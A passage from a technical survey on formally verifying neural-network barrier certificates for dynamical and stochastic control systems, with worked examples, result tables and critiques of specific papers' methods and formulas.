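Some evidence suggests that the extra work yields larger safe regions. On the obstacle problem, a verified network with 32 units had a safe region of volume 37.8, while the best of five sum-of-squares polynomials reached 31.4. However, the polynomials of degree 8 and 10 gave smaller regions than the one of degree 6, so the polynomial search clearly did not find the largest regions available.

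### Training for fewer pieces

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces both the number of pieces and the computation needed to find them. During training, for samples where B is close to 0, it replaces each unit's on-off state with a smooth value between 0 and 1. It then clusters these samples and penalises differences between the patterns within each cluster. As a result, neighbouring parts of the barrier tend to share a pattern, though distant parts can still differ.

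On a spacecraft problem, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 for a network with four layers of eight units. The network still covered the same share of the safe region. The effect was sometimes much smaller, and one obstacle-avoidance network went only from 116 pieces to 98.

The verifier searches for these pieces without using boxes. It draws a line from an initial state to an unsafe one and bisects it until it finds a piece that touches the barrier. It then flips one unit at a time and solves a linear program to check whether the barrier reaches the place where that unit switches. If so, the piece on the other side also touches the barrier, and the search continues from it.

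At corners, where pieces meet, SEEV runs simple tests first. If zero input is safe on all the adjoining pieces, the corner is safe. If inputs are unlimited and one of them pushes B in the same direction on every adjoining piece, a large enough value of that input makes the corner safe. Only the remaining corners need a nonlinear program.

| System (state variables) | Hidden layers × units | Boundary pieces | SEEV | 2023 method |
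|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2) | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Obstacle (3) | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft (6) | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| Peruffo model (8) | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | none in 3 h |

The first row favors the new method because the Darboux network has only 15 boundary pieces, and a search that visits only boundary pieces benefits most when there are few of them. The network of the same size in the 2023 paper had 1,150. The gains of five to ten times in the next two rows are probably more typical in low dimensions. Avoiding boxes matters far more in eight dimensions. But the unsafe region of the eight-dimensional model, as printed, again lies entirely outside the domain, so the last row compares speed on a problem that isn't a meaningful test of safety.

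The verifier also returns violating states for further training. Over 24 runs on the Darboux and eight-variable systems, training without these counterexamples produced one certificate that passed, and training with them produced 12.

### Proving and refuting a certificate

Ren and colleagues return to the fixed closed loop, and their condition makes it unnecessary to check intersections. If r pieces meet at a point, they form 2ʳ - 1 combinations, but the condition requires checking at most r inequalities. Their algorithm also starts by bisecting a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves from each valid piece to its neighbours. It finds every valid piece if the barrier is connected.

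For each piece, a local optimiser looks for a barrier point where Ḃ is positive. One such point proves that the candidate is not a barrier certificate, even if Ḃ is larger elsewhere. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. For linear systems, a linear program determines whether such a point exists.

The signs of B are easy to check once the program has the pieces. If the initial set is connected and the barrier doesn't pass through it, B has the same sign on the whole set, so checking its sign at one sample is enough. The same goes for the unsafe set.

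The tests covered 24 networks on four systems. The method proved 17 valid and refuted the other seven. These rows include the largest cases:

| System (state variables) | Hidden layers × units | Valid pieces | Result | Time | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 (2) | 1 × 32 | 48 | valid | 3.9 s | valid, 24 s |
| Arch3 (2) | 1 × 128 | 188 | invalid | 205 s | unknown, 198 s |
| Complex (3) | 2 × 96 | 15,558 | valid | 5.5 h | out of memory |
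| Linear4d (4) | 2 × 24 | 11,522 | invalid | 6.3 h | out of memory |
| Decay (6) | 2 × 8 | 687 | valid | 348 s | unknown, 4,381 s |
| Decay (6) | 2 × 12 | 7,728 | invalid | 8.6 h | out of memory |

The 2023 method proved five of the 24 valid, all on Arch3, and gave no answer on the rest. It cannot refute a candidate because its condition applies only to the inside of a piece, while an optimiser has to include the edges, so a violation at an edge was inconclusive. The new theorem shows that such a violation does refute the candidate if the piece is valid. Ren and colleagues call their method the first that can refute a ReLU certificate, which is slightly overstated, since SEEV already returned violating states.

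The seven failures come from training. All four systems are safe, and the function |x|² - 4, where |x| is the distance from the origin, is a valid certificate for each.

The comparison also leaves out SEEV, which seems to find pieces much faster. On the largest Decay network, Ren and colleagues' program took about four seconds per piece to search and only 13 seconds in total to check the Lie derivative. SEEV took about 0.01 seconds per piece, including the check, on its six-dimensional spacecraft network. The programs, computers and networks differ, but SEEV was about 400 times faster per piece, so combining its search with Ren and colleagues' simpler condition seems worth trying.

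None of these closed loops contains a neural controller. The theorem allows one, but its own kinks or curves would make the solver's problem harder on every piece.

### Treating the ReLU's derivative as a step function

Ren and colleagues criticise two earlier approaches to continuous-time ReLU certificates. *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (2022) uses mixed-integer programs, and *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024) uses bound propagation. Both take the derivative of a ReLU to be a step function, 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and then bound the resulting Lie derivative.

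Ren and colleagues explain in their appendix that the usual theorem requires B to be continuously differentiable, with a nonzero gradient on the barrier. A ReLU network is not continuously differentiable, and assigning a value to the derivative at the kink doesn't change that. This leaves a gap in the justification, but the appendix gives no example of an invalid certificate that either method would accept.

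The gap could matter even for ẋ = 1 with B = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x), which equals x. If a verifier sets the derivative of each ReLU to 0 at its kink, the computed Lie derivative is 0 at the barrier, x = 0, because both units are at their kinks there. B then passes the weak condition, although every trajectory that starts below 0 crosses the barrier. If each derivative may instead be either 0 or 1, the largest possible Lie derivative is 2 and the verifier rejects B.

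For a fixed closed loop with a regular boundary, bounds that allow both values are therefore safe to use. They include the true slope of every valid piece, so any certificate that passes them also meets Ren and colleagues' condition, although they may reject some valid certificates. The criticism is stronger for control barrier functions, the subject of the 2024 paper. The diamond with a free input has safe inputs wherever its gradient exists, so a verifier will detect the bad corner only if it requires a single input to work for all the slopes that meet there.

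## Smooth networks: bounding the gradient, after training and during it

A network of tanh units has a gradient at every state, so a verifier doesn't have to find flat pieces or treat corners separately. However, the gradient varies between states, so the verifier has to bound it over whole regions. Vertovec and colleagues do this for trained networks, while Kranzlmüller and colleagues do it during training. Both methods enclose the gradient of B and the vector field over a small region, then bound their product, the Lie derivative.

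Suppose the gradient of B is between 1 and 2 on some interval, and the flow ẋ is between -3 and -1. Their product is between -6 and -1, so B falls everywhere on the interval. If the flow is instead between -3 and 0.5, the product is between -6 and 1. Either B rises somewhere or the bounds are too loose, so the verifier splits the interval and checks each half.

### Linear bounds on a product

With several state variables, the Lie derivative is a sum of products, and bounding each product separately can be very wasteful. Take the system ẋ = -x + 2y, ẏ = -y - 2x with B = x² + y² - 1. The Lie derivative is -2x² - 2y², which is -2 everywhere on the barrier. The barrier crosses the square where x and y are both between 0.5 and 0.9. On this square, intervals give:

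- 2x is at most 1.8 and -x + 2y is at most 1.3, so the first product is at most 2.34.
- 2y is at least 1 and -y - 2x is at most -1.5, so the second product is at most -1.5.

The interval calculation gives an upper bound of 0.84 on the sum, which proves nothing, although the true maximum on the square is -1. The bound is loose because the calculation doesn't account for the same x and y appearing in both products.

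McCormick relaxation replaces each product with linear bounds, by the same argument as for the product xy in the discrete-time section. If p is at most p₁ and q is at least q₀, then

pq ≤ p₁q + q₀p - p₁q₀.

Swapping the roles of p and q gives a second upper bound, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. Vertovec and colleagues use equal weights in their experiments. In the example, the averaged bounds are 2.8y - 0.74 for the first product and 3.18 - 2.8x - 5.6y for the second. Part of the y terms cancels when they are added, leaving 2.44 - 2.8x - 2.8y. This is at most -0.36 on the square, so the verifier can prove that B falls on the whole square without splitting it.

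The precursor of this approach is *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, which works on ReLU networks. It covers the barrier with boxes and keeps the bound on the Lie derivative linear in x, whereas earlier verifiers switched to interval arithmetic for the final product. This raised the share of the barrier it could verify by 20% and reduced the total time.

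### The gradient of a tanh network

By the chain rule, the gradient of B is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Each Jacobian is the layer's weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of that unit's activation at its current input. The weights are fixed, so only the slopes need bounds. The slope of tanh at v is 1 - tanh²(v), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1 when v = 0.

For a unit whose input is between 0 and 0.6, the slope is between 0.71 and 1. Vertovec and colleagues enclose it between two parallel lines:

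1 - 0.481v ≤ slope ≤ 1.061 - 0.481v.

At any given v, these lines leave an uncertainty of 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the plain interval.

The method starts with the last layer's Jacobian and works backwards. At each step it multiplies the current bounds by the Jacobian of the preceding layer, applies McCormick relaxation to every product of two entries, and rewrites the result in terms of that layer's inputs. This gives an upper and a lower bound on each component of the gradient, linear in x. Each layer loosens the bounds somewhat, so deeper networks tend to need smaller regions.

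A simpler option is to drop the lines and use the exact range of each slope, 0.71 to 1 in the example. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a tool called LightCROWN. The baseline in the paper gets looser slope ranges from generic linear relaxations. On a six-dimensional quadrotor, with a network trained on worst-case perturbations of the states, LightCROWN raised the share of verified boxes along the barrier from 37.5% to 92.8% and cut the time from 1,503 to 903 seconds. With ordinary training, the share rose from 48.8% to 71.2%.

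These are large gains, but no network in the main comparison passed on every box, and a single unverified box leaves a certificate unproven. Under a stricter form of the condition, LightCROWN verified fewer of the boxes for a car model than the baseline did (47.9% against 50.5%). A tighter bound cannot fail where a looser one passes, so the two programs probably differ in some other way too.

A more serious problem is that LightCROWN can miss parts of the barrier. It evaluates B at the corners of each grid cell and keeps only the cells where the signs differ. On a cell from -1 to 1, the function B = 0.25 - x² is negative at both ends but positive in the middle, so LightCROWN would discard the cell and never check the barrier inside it. Zhang and colleagues assume that B is nearly monotonic on small cells, which would exclude such cases, but they don't check this assumption. Vertovec and colleagues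 avoid the problem by computing guaranteed bounds on B in every region.

### The dynamics and the best input

For the vector field, Vertovec and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion around the centre of each region and bound the remainder with second derivatives. For sin x, the remainder within a distance r of the centre is at most r²/2, so halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter. If the dynamics contain a neural network, the linear bounds come from ordinary bound propagation instead. The method could therefore handle a neural controller, although none of the experiments includes one.

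The paper verifies control barrier functions, which leave the choice of input open. At every safe state with B ≤ 0, some allowed input must give Ḃ ≤ -αB. All experiments use α = 1.

Each input has a lower and an upper limit and enters the dynamics linearly, so one of the limits always minimizes Ḃ. For example, suppose ẋ = x + u, with B = x² - 1 and u between -2 and 2. The coefficient of u in Ḃ is 2x, which is between 1.8 and 2.2 when x is between 0.9 and 1.1. The best choice is therefore u = -2, which lowers Ḃ by at least 3.6. The rest of Ḃ is 2x², which is at most 2.42, so Ḃ is at most -1.18 on the whole interval.

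Two of the paper's formulas are wrong as printed. The formula for the best input uses the wrong bound on the coefficient when the input is at its lower limit. With the bounds above, it gives a reduction of 4.4 for u = -2, but only 3.6 is guaranteed. The formula for the lower line for tanh is wrong on an interval that contains 0. If the interval runs from -0.1 to 3, the line reaches almost 3, but tanh never exceeds 1. Both formulas are easy to correct. The tanh line, for example, could use the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. The program may already use correct versions, and the results below are proofs only if it does.

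### Splitting simplices

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 corners, and a linear function on it is always largest at one of them. The verifier can therefore check a linear bound on the whole simplex by evaluating it n + 1 times. It treats each simplex as follows:

1. If B is positive throughout, the simplex passes.
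2. If the simplex contains only safe states and the upper bound on Ḃ + αB is at most 0 for the best input, it also passes.
3. If the bounds in the opposite direction prove a violation at some state, the candidate is invalid and that state is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the longest edge in half, which gives two smaller simplices, and checks each of them.

Most verifiers split boxes along the coordinate axes. Vertovec and colleagues argue that this is less effective here because the barrier condition mixes the coordinates, but they report no experiment that compares boxes with simplices. Simplices also become harder to use in high dimensions, because the standard way to cut an n-dimensional box into simplices gives n! pieces before any refinement, which is 24 in four dimensions and 40,320 in eight.

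As with boxes, most of the splitting happens where B or the condition is close to 0.

### Results against dReal

The experiments use versions of the Darboux, exponential, polynomial and obstacle models from earlier sections. They also use two new models with control inputs, one with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. Training first teaches the network to separate safe from unsafe states and then adds the condition on Ḃ. The training loss does not reward tight bounds.

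The verifier proved all six networks valid. For the four models without inputs, Vertovec and colleagues gave the same networks to dReal:

| Model type | Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| No input | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| No input | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| No input | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
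| With input | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| With input | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

On the problems that dReal finished, the new method was more than 300 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from processing many regions at once on a graphics card, though the card had only 6 GB of memory.

Network size and dimension affect the time in different ways. The network with 512 hidden units took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 for the others, but it didn't need an unusual number of regions. The system in the last row, presumably the cart-pole, needed over 100 times as many regions as any other. Adding state variables is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than enlarging the network.

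The proofs also don't cover the edges of the state space. In the two-dimensional model with inputs, x₂ follows ẋ₂ = -x₂² + u₂, where u₂ is at most 0.5. Once x₂ is below about -0.71, it keeps falling whatever the controller does, until it leaves the domain. For the cart-pole, the safety requirement concerns only the cart's position, while the domain limits the pole's angle to 30 degrees. A valid certificate therefore doesn't show that the pole stays up, and it no longer applies once the pole falls past 30 degrees.

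### Making the loss a proof

The same kind of bounds can guide training. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues run a verifier inside the training loop and draw new training data from regions where the bounds fail. This resembles a counterexample loop, except that the verifier returns regions it could not prove safe, which may or may not contain a violation.

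Kranzlmüller and colleagues go further and put the bounds in the loss. They represent sets of states as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors, called generators, and contains every point you can reach from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by its own factor between -1 and 1. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and adding (1, 1) as a third generator gives a hexagon.

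The program maps a zonotope through a linear layer exactly by mapping its centre and generators. For a curved activation, it approximates the curve with a straight line and adds a generator to cover the error. Shared factors also preserve the relationships between quantities, which plain intervals do not. For example, if x = β and u = -0.5β, then x + u is exactly 0.5β.

With a small margin ε > 0, the loss is the sum of three terms:

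- max(0, ε - the lower bound of B on the unsafe set)
- max(0, the upper bound of B on the initial set)
- for each zonotope in a cover of the barrier, max(0, ε + the upper bound of Ḃ on that zonotope)

Take ẋ = -x with initial states between -1 and 1, unsafe states between 2 and 3, and ε = 0.01. For the candidate B(x) = x, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. If the program encloses the barrier between -0.1 and 0.1, Ḃ = -x may be as high as 0.1 there, so the third term is 0.11. If training then lowers the bias until B(x) = x - 1.5, B is at least 0.5 on the unsafe set and at most -0.5 on the initial set, and Ḃ is close to -1.5 around the barrier. The loss is now 0, which proves that B is valid, whereas a loss of 0 in training on sampled states would show only that B meets the conditions at those states.

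### Enclosing the barrier

The third term needs a cover of the barrier, and the barrier moves whenever the weights change, so the program computes a new cover in every training step, starting from the whole state space.

The shared factors make this efficient. For example, if B = x² - 2 on the interval from 0 to 2, substituting x = 1 + β gives B = -1 + 2β + β². Since β² is between 0 and 1, B equals -0.5 + 2β plus an error between -0.5 and 0.5. B can be 0 only if 2β is between 0 and 1, so the barrier must lie between x = 1 and x = 1.5. Repeating the calculation on this smaller interval narrows it to between 1.4 and 1.425. The true value is √2, about 1.414.

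In more dimensions, each step trims a zonotope to a slab around the barrier. A flat slab fits a curved barrier badly, so the program also splits the zonotopes and discards any that cannot contain a zero.

For each remaining zonotope, the program bounds the gradient by working back through the layers, as Vertovec and colleagues do. It computes the flow exactly for linear systems and bounds it with interval arithmetic for others. On the interval from 1.4 to 1.425 with ẋ = -x, the gradient 2x is at least 2.8 and the flow is at most -1.4, so Ḃ is at most -3.92.

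Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that the time for one training step is proportional to the number of zonotopes and otherwise polynomial in the dimension and network size. They conclude that the method scales to high dimensions. This does not follow for curved barriers, because the number of zonotopes of a given width needed to cover one can grow exponentially with the dimension.

### How much depends on the settings

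The method succeeded in every run of the main comparison with Fossil and other tools, but eight of the 13 certificates are single linear layers, whose gradients are constant and need no bounding. The other five have at most ten hidden units and are for systems with two or three state variables.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues also chose the network, the learning rate and the splitting for each problem separately. They tested how much this matters by training three networks on three of the problems, with four ways of splitting and ten runs for each combination. The table shows the range of success rates over the four ways of splitting.

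| Problem (state variables) | Linear network | One hidden layer of 8 | Two hidden layers of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo (4) | 100% | 40–90% | 30–50% |
| Lyapunov (3) | 20–60% | 0–100% | 0–80% |
| Exponential (2) | 0% | 0–60% | 0–90% |

On the exponential model, the linear network always failed, and two of the four ways of splitting failed with every network. A perfect success rate in the main comparison therefore reflects good settings as well as a good method. A new user would have to find such settings by trial and error, which would probably take much longer than the reported runs.

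In the first row, the network with hidden layers fails more often than the linear network, probably because it is harder to train and its bounds are looser. Lack of expressive power is unlikely to be the reason, since a network with hidden layers can come very close to a flat barrier. Its successful runs also took much longer, averaging between 47 and 440 seconds, compared with about one second for the linear network.

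### Exact bounds from monotonicity

Alavi and colleagues also train networks so that a successful run ends with a proof, but their method handles systems with thousands of state variables. This is possible because the systems are monotone, meaning that raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. They use a network whose output B never falls when a state variable rises.

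On any box of states, B(x) is then smallest at the lowest corner, and B(x') is largest when x is the highest corner. The step condition therefore holds on the box if B is positive at the lowest corner or if the highest corner leads to a state with B ≤ 0. Checking this takes two evaluations in any dimension, and the bounds are exact. Alavi and colleagues prove that restricting B in this way loses no generality if raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one.

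A large system can still need many boxes, but the number of simulator runs grows only linearly with the dimension if the division of the state space meets certain conditions. Systems without this structure, such as the cart-pole, need the looser bounds and the splitting.

### Verifying afterwards or training on sets

| | Vertovec and colleagues | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they certify | control barrier function with a free input | barrier certificate for a fixed closed loop |
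| Most state variables | 4 | 9 with a flat barrier, 4 with a curved one |
| Largest network | 512 hidden units | 10 hidden units |
| Longest reported time | 2,147 s, without training | 440 s on average, with training |
| Counterexamples | yes | no |

Verification after training has so far handled much larger networks than verification during training, but neither method has handled more than four state variables with a curved certificate. Their running times can't be compared, because the networks are too different and only one method's time includes training.

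Neither group tested its bounds on the other's networks, so there is no direct evidence about which are tighter. Both methods track how the gradient depends on the state. For nonlinear systems, however, Kranzlmüller and colleagues bound the flow with intervals and lose the kind of cancellation that mattered in the example with the square, so Vertovec and colleagues' bounds are probably tighter for those systems. Both methods use ordinary rounded arithmetic, so their proofs are exact only up to rounding.

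If set-based training stops with a positive loss, the user doesn't know whether the system is unsafe, the network is too small or the bounds are too loose. The simplex method can prove that a candidate is wrong and return a violating state. Vertovec and colleagues suggest using these states in a counterexample loop but have not tested this.

It's less clear whether training for tight bounds makes a network less expressive. Steep or strongly curved networks tend to have loose bounds, so the set-based loss favours flatter ones. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use small networks, which is consistent with reduced expressiveness but doesn't establish it, because nobody has trained the same network with and without the set-based loss and compared the safe regions. Shi and colleagues' results for Lyapunov functions point the other way, since training on boxes gave larger verified regions than training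 on counterexamples. One could test this by training a large tanh network on samples, fine-tuning a copy with the set-based loss, and verifying both with the simplex method.

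## Random disturbances and unknown dynamics

Checking a barrier condition requires knowing the system's next state. Wind and sensor errors make that state random, and some systems have no usable equations, only a simulator. A certificate can still bound the probability of an accident when disturbances are random. If only a simulator is available, the strength of the guarantee depends on what else we know about the system.

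### Bounding the probability of failure

Let the next state be x' = f(x, v), where v is a random disturbance with a known distribution, drawn anew at each step. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so no bounded set is certain to contain the system forever. A stochastic barrier certificate therefore meets weaker conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≤ η for every initial state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
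- From every safe state x, the expected value of B(x') is at most B(x) + β.

The probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps is then at most η + βN. With η = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and N = 500, the bound is 6%.

For the proof, suppose the system stops as soon as it enters the unsafe set, and let M = B(x) + β(N - t) at step t. Each step raises the first term by at most β on average and lowers the second by β, so the expected value of M never rises, which makes M a supermartingale. M starts at or below η + βN, so its expected value at step N is at most that too. At step N, M equals B(x), which is at least 1 if the system has entered the unsafe set and at least 0 otherwise. The probability that the system has entered the unsafe set is therefore at most the expected value of M, and so at most η + βN.

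The numbers above fit the system x' = 0.5x + v, where v is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02. Initial states have |x| ≤ 0.2, unsafe states have |x| ≥ 2, and B = x²/4. The 6% bound is far too high, because the state soon settles within about 0.1 of the origin. Replacing B with x⁴/16, which is much flatter near the origin, lowers the bound to 0.012%. The bound can therefore depend heavily on the choice of function, which is a good reason to try neural networks.

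The bound for x²/4 also grows with time and reaches 100% after 9,900 steps. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops conditions for the opposite bound, an upper limit on the probability of staying safe. Comparing the two bounds would show how conservative a certificate is.

### Learning a stochastic certificate

A neural B is hard to check because the expected value of B(x') has no closed formula. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) divides both the state space and the noise into cells. For each pair of cells, bound propagation gives an upper bound on B(x') that is linear in x and v. The average of a linear function over a noise cell depends only on the cell's probability and the average noise inside it, and both have simple formulas for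 common distributions. Summing the averaged bounds over the noise cells and subtracting a lower bound on B(x) gives a value of β for each state cell, and the largest of these values is the certified β.

The training loss includes η + βN, so training directly lowers the certified failure probability. Mathiesen and colleagues compared networks that have three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units against sum-of-squares polynomials of degree up to 15. The table gives the resulting bounds on the failure probability.

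| System (state variables) | Best polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (2) | 0.024% | 0.003% |
| Polynomial (2) | 31.9% | 0.8% |
| Dubins car (3) | 100% or no result | 13.0% |

The network makes a big difference on the second and third systems. On the linear system, the polynomial took minutes and the network took a few hours, so the polynomial is probably the better choice there.

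The bounds hold on a bounded domain X, but Gaussian noise can throw the state out of X, so the method stops the process when this happens and sets B to 0 outside X. However, the paper's definition of safety counts leaving X as a failure. Suppose every safe state jumps straight out of X. Then a B that is 0 on the safe states meets all the conditions with η = β = 0, so the certified failure probability is 0 although failure is certain. The bound therefore covers only entry into the unsafe part of X before the state leaves X. Setting B to 1 outside X would make the bound cover leaving X as well.

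### Dynamics that are themselves a network

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* uses a neural network for the dynamics rather than for the barrier B, which is a polynomial of degree 4. The network models a robot together with its controller, and Gaussian noise v is added to its output y. In each region of the state space, linear bounds enclose y. The expected value of B(y + v) is a polynomial in y, because the averages of v, v² and so on are constants. A sum-of-squares program can therefore search for the B with the smallest η + βN.

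If the resulting bound is too weak, a second program adds a constant control input in each region where β is too large. The table shows results with the finest division of the state space for each network.

| Model (state variables) | Hidden layers × units | β | Safety | Safety with added input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 1 × 64 | 0.005 | 99.5% | not needed |
| Pendulum (2) | 5 × 64 | 0.458 | 49.2% | 95.1% |
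| Cart-pole (4) | 2 × 128 | 0.666 | 33.1% | 99.7% |
| Husky robot (5) | 1 × 512 | 1 | 0% | 95.1% |
| Acrobot (6) | 1 × 512 | 0.863 | 8.8% | 95.1% |

These percentages match the formula 1 - (η + βN) only for N = 1, so they cover a single time step. Without added input, even the best result (β = 0.005) would give no guarantee after 200 steps. The results with added input are much stronger than they look, because β falls to 0.000001 and a thousand steps lower the bound by only 0.1 percentage points.

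The choice of input relies on the claim that sum-of-squares polynomials are convex, which is false. For example, (x² - 1)² is a square with two separate minima. The guarantee doesn't depend on this claim, because the algorithm recomputes β after adding the input, but the chosen input may not be the best one. The proof covers only the network and not the real robot, as with the learned quadrotor model in VNN-COMP.

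### From 95% to 99.9999%

A safety-critical system usually needs a failure probability far below 5%. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) proves that a system reaches a goal before any unsafe state with probability at least ρ, with no time limit. The certificate V is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 - ρ) on the unsafe ones. Outside the goal, V must fall on average at every step wherever it is below 1/(1 - ρ).

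For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and unsafe sets. Such a steep function is hard to learn and check, so Badings and colleagues train its logarithm instead, which rises only from 0 to 13.8. Their verifier checks V at grid points with a safety margin that depends on V's Lipschitz constant. In one example, using the logarithm allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction.

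They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants by weighting each unit according to how much it can affect the output. For a small example network, multiplying the norms of the layers gives 10, while their full method gives the exact value, 4.

Both the controller and the certificate have three hidden layers of 128 units. On four problems with two state variables, the method proved 99.9999% in 42 to 175 seconds on average. On the pendulum, the same program without the two improvements took 721 seconds to prove 80% and failed to prove 90%. The method still did less well with more state variables. It reached 99.99% but not 99.9999% on a three-variable robot, and on a four-variable system it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. The theory also assumes bounded noise and known equations.

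### Covering the gaps between samples

The same kind of Lipschitz grid can prove a barrier condition when the equations are unknown. If the condition is g(x) ≤ 0 and g has Lipschitz constant L, then a value of at most -Lr at a grid point guarantees that the condition holds at every state within distance r.

For x' = 0.5x with x between -3 and 3 and B(x) = x² - 1, the stricter step condition B(x') ≤ 0.5B(x) holds wherever the left side minus the right, -0.5 - 0.25x², is at most zero. This difference is never above -0.5, and its slope is at most 1.5 in size, so a check at one grid point proves the condition for all states within 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 of it. Nine simulator runs, one per grid point, are therefore enough to prove the condition on the whole interval.

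In ten dimensions, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 over a box with sides of length 1 has 10 billion points. At a thousand simulator runs per second, checking them all takes almost four months. The margin also has to be about three times as large as in one dimension, because the corners of each cell are farther from its centre.

The simulator can't supply L either. Comparing samples gives only a lower estimate, since the function may be steeper between them. If the assumed L is too small, the result doesn't prove that the system is safe.

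Sometimes one knows the form of the equations but not the coefficients. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, find them from a single trajectory. Suppose x' = ax + bx³ and the trajectory is 1, 0.4, 0.1936. The two steps give two linear equations, whose only solution is a = 0.5 and b = -0.1. An SMT solver can then check a neural certificate against the recovered model. The recovery is exact only if the measurements contain no noise and the list of possible terms is complete. If the real system also has an x⁵ term that is not on the list, the proof does not apply to it.

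### Guarantees from random samples

Random testing avoids the exponential growth in computation but gives up certainty. Suppose a program tests a fixed certificate by simulating independent trajectories from random starting states. If more than 1% of all trajectories violated the certificate's conditions, the chance that 1,375 simulated ones would all pass would be below one in a million. If all 1,375 do pass, one can therefore be 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of trajectories violate the conditions. Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The number of trajectories needed does not depend on the number of dimensions.

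This calculation requires fresh test data. The scenario approach gives a similar guarantee using the training data itself. Suppose a program trains on 5,000 trajectories, but just ten of them would have been enough to produce the same certificate. The other 4,990 then work almost like test data. With a correction for the many ways to choose ten trajectories, the simplest upper bound on the share of trajectories that violate the conditions is 1.7%, again with 99.9999% confidence. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) applies this idea, known as compression, to neural certificates in discrete time. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends it to continuous time by bounding the difference between a sampled trajectory and the complete one.

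Conformal methods need less data than the scenario approach but give a weaker guarantee. They give each trajectory a score, such as the largest amount by which it violates a condition. If 99 test trajectories and one new one are drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new score is above all the others with probability at most 1%. But this 1% is an average over all possible test sets, and the chance of drawing a set for which the true rate is above 1% can be as high as 37%. The scenario approach also controls this second probability, which is why it needs more data.

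Neither method shows that every trajectory is safe. The 1% of trajectories that may fail could all start in one corner of the initial set, and a system that always starts there could then fail every time. The guarantee no longer holds if the real starting states follow a different distribution from the samples.

The probability can also be over models instead of trajectories. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose full state cannot be measured. The method draws many plausible models from a Bayesian analysis of the measurements and finds one certificate for all of them. If the certificate also holds for further models, it is valid for the true system with high probability. This guarantee covers every trajectory of the true system but depends on the assumptions behind the Bayesian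 analysis.

Recent work addresses systems that are both noisy and partly unknown. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers safety over a single step when the system's equations are unknown, and *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) covers safety over all future time when the noise distribution is unknown.

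### Monotone systems

Alavi and colleagues obtain real proofs from simulator runs, without a Lipschitz constant, because they know the system is monotone. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. One example is a road network in which no segment may exceed a certain traffic density.

Such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate. Only the step from safety to a certificate needs an argument, which adapts the one for general discrete-time systems. If the system is safe, let B be -1 at every reachable state and at every state that lies below a reachable one in all variables, and 1 elsewhere. This B is monotone and is -1 on the initial states. It is 1 on the unsafe states, because a reachable state above an unsafe one would itself be unsafe. If x lies below a reachable state y, then x' lies below y', which is also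 reachable, so the system cannot leave the set where B is -1.

Because two corners are enough to check a box, finitely many checks cover the state space. If the boxes are too large, the checks may fail even though the system is safe. To allow larger boxes, the method uses a weaker step condition, which requires B to be at most 0 at the next state only if it was at most 0 at the last K states. The program must also simulate the first K states from the initial set. On a model with two road segments, the method needed four boxes with K = 100 and 103,000 with K = 1.

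| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators, power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Lotka-Volterra populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
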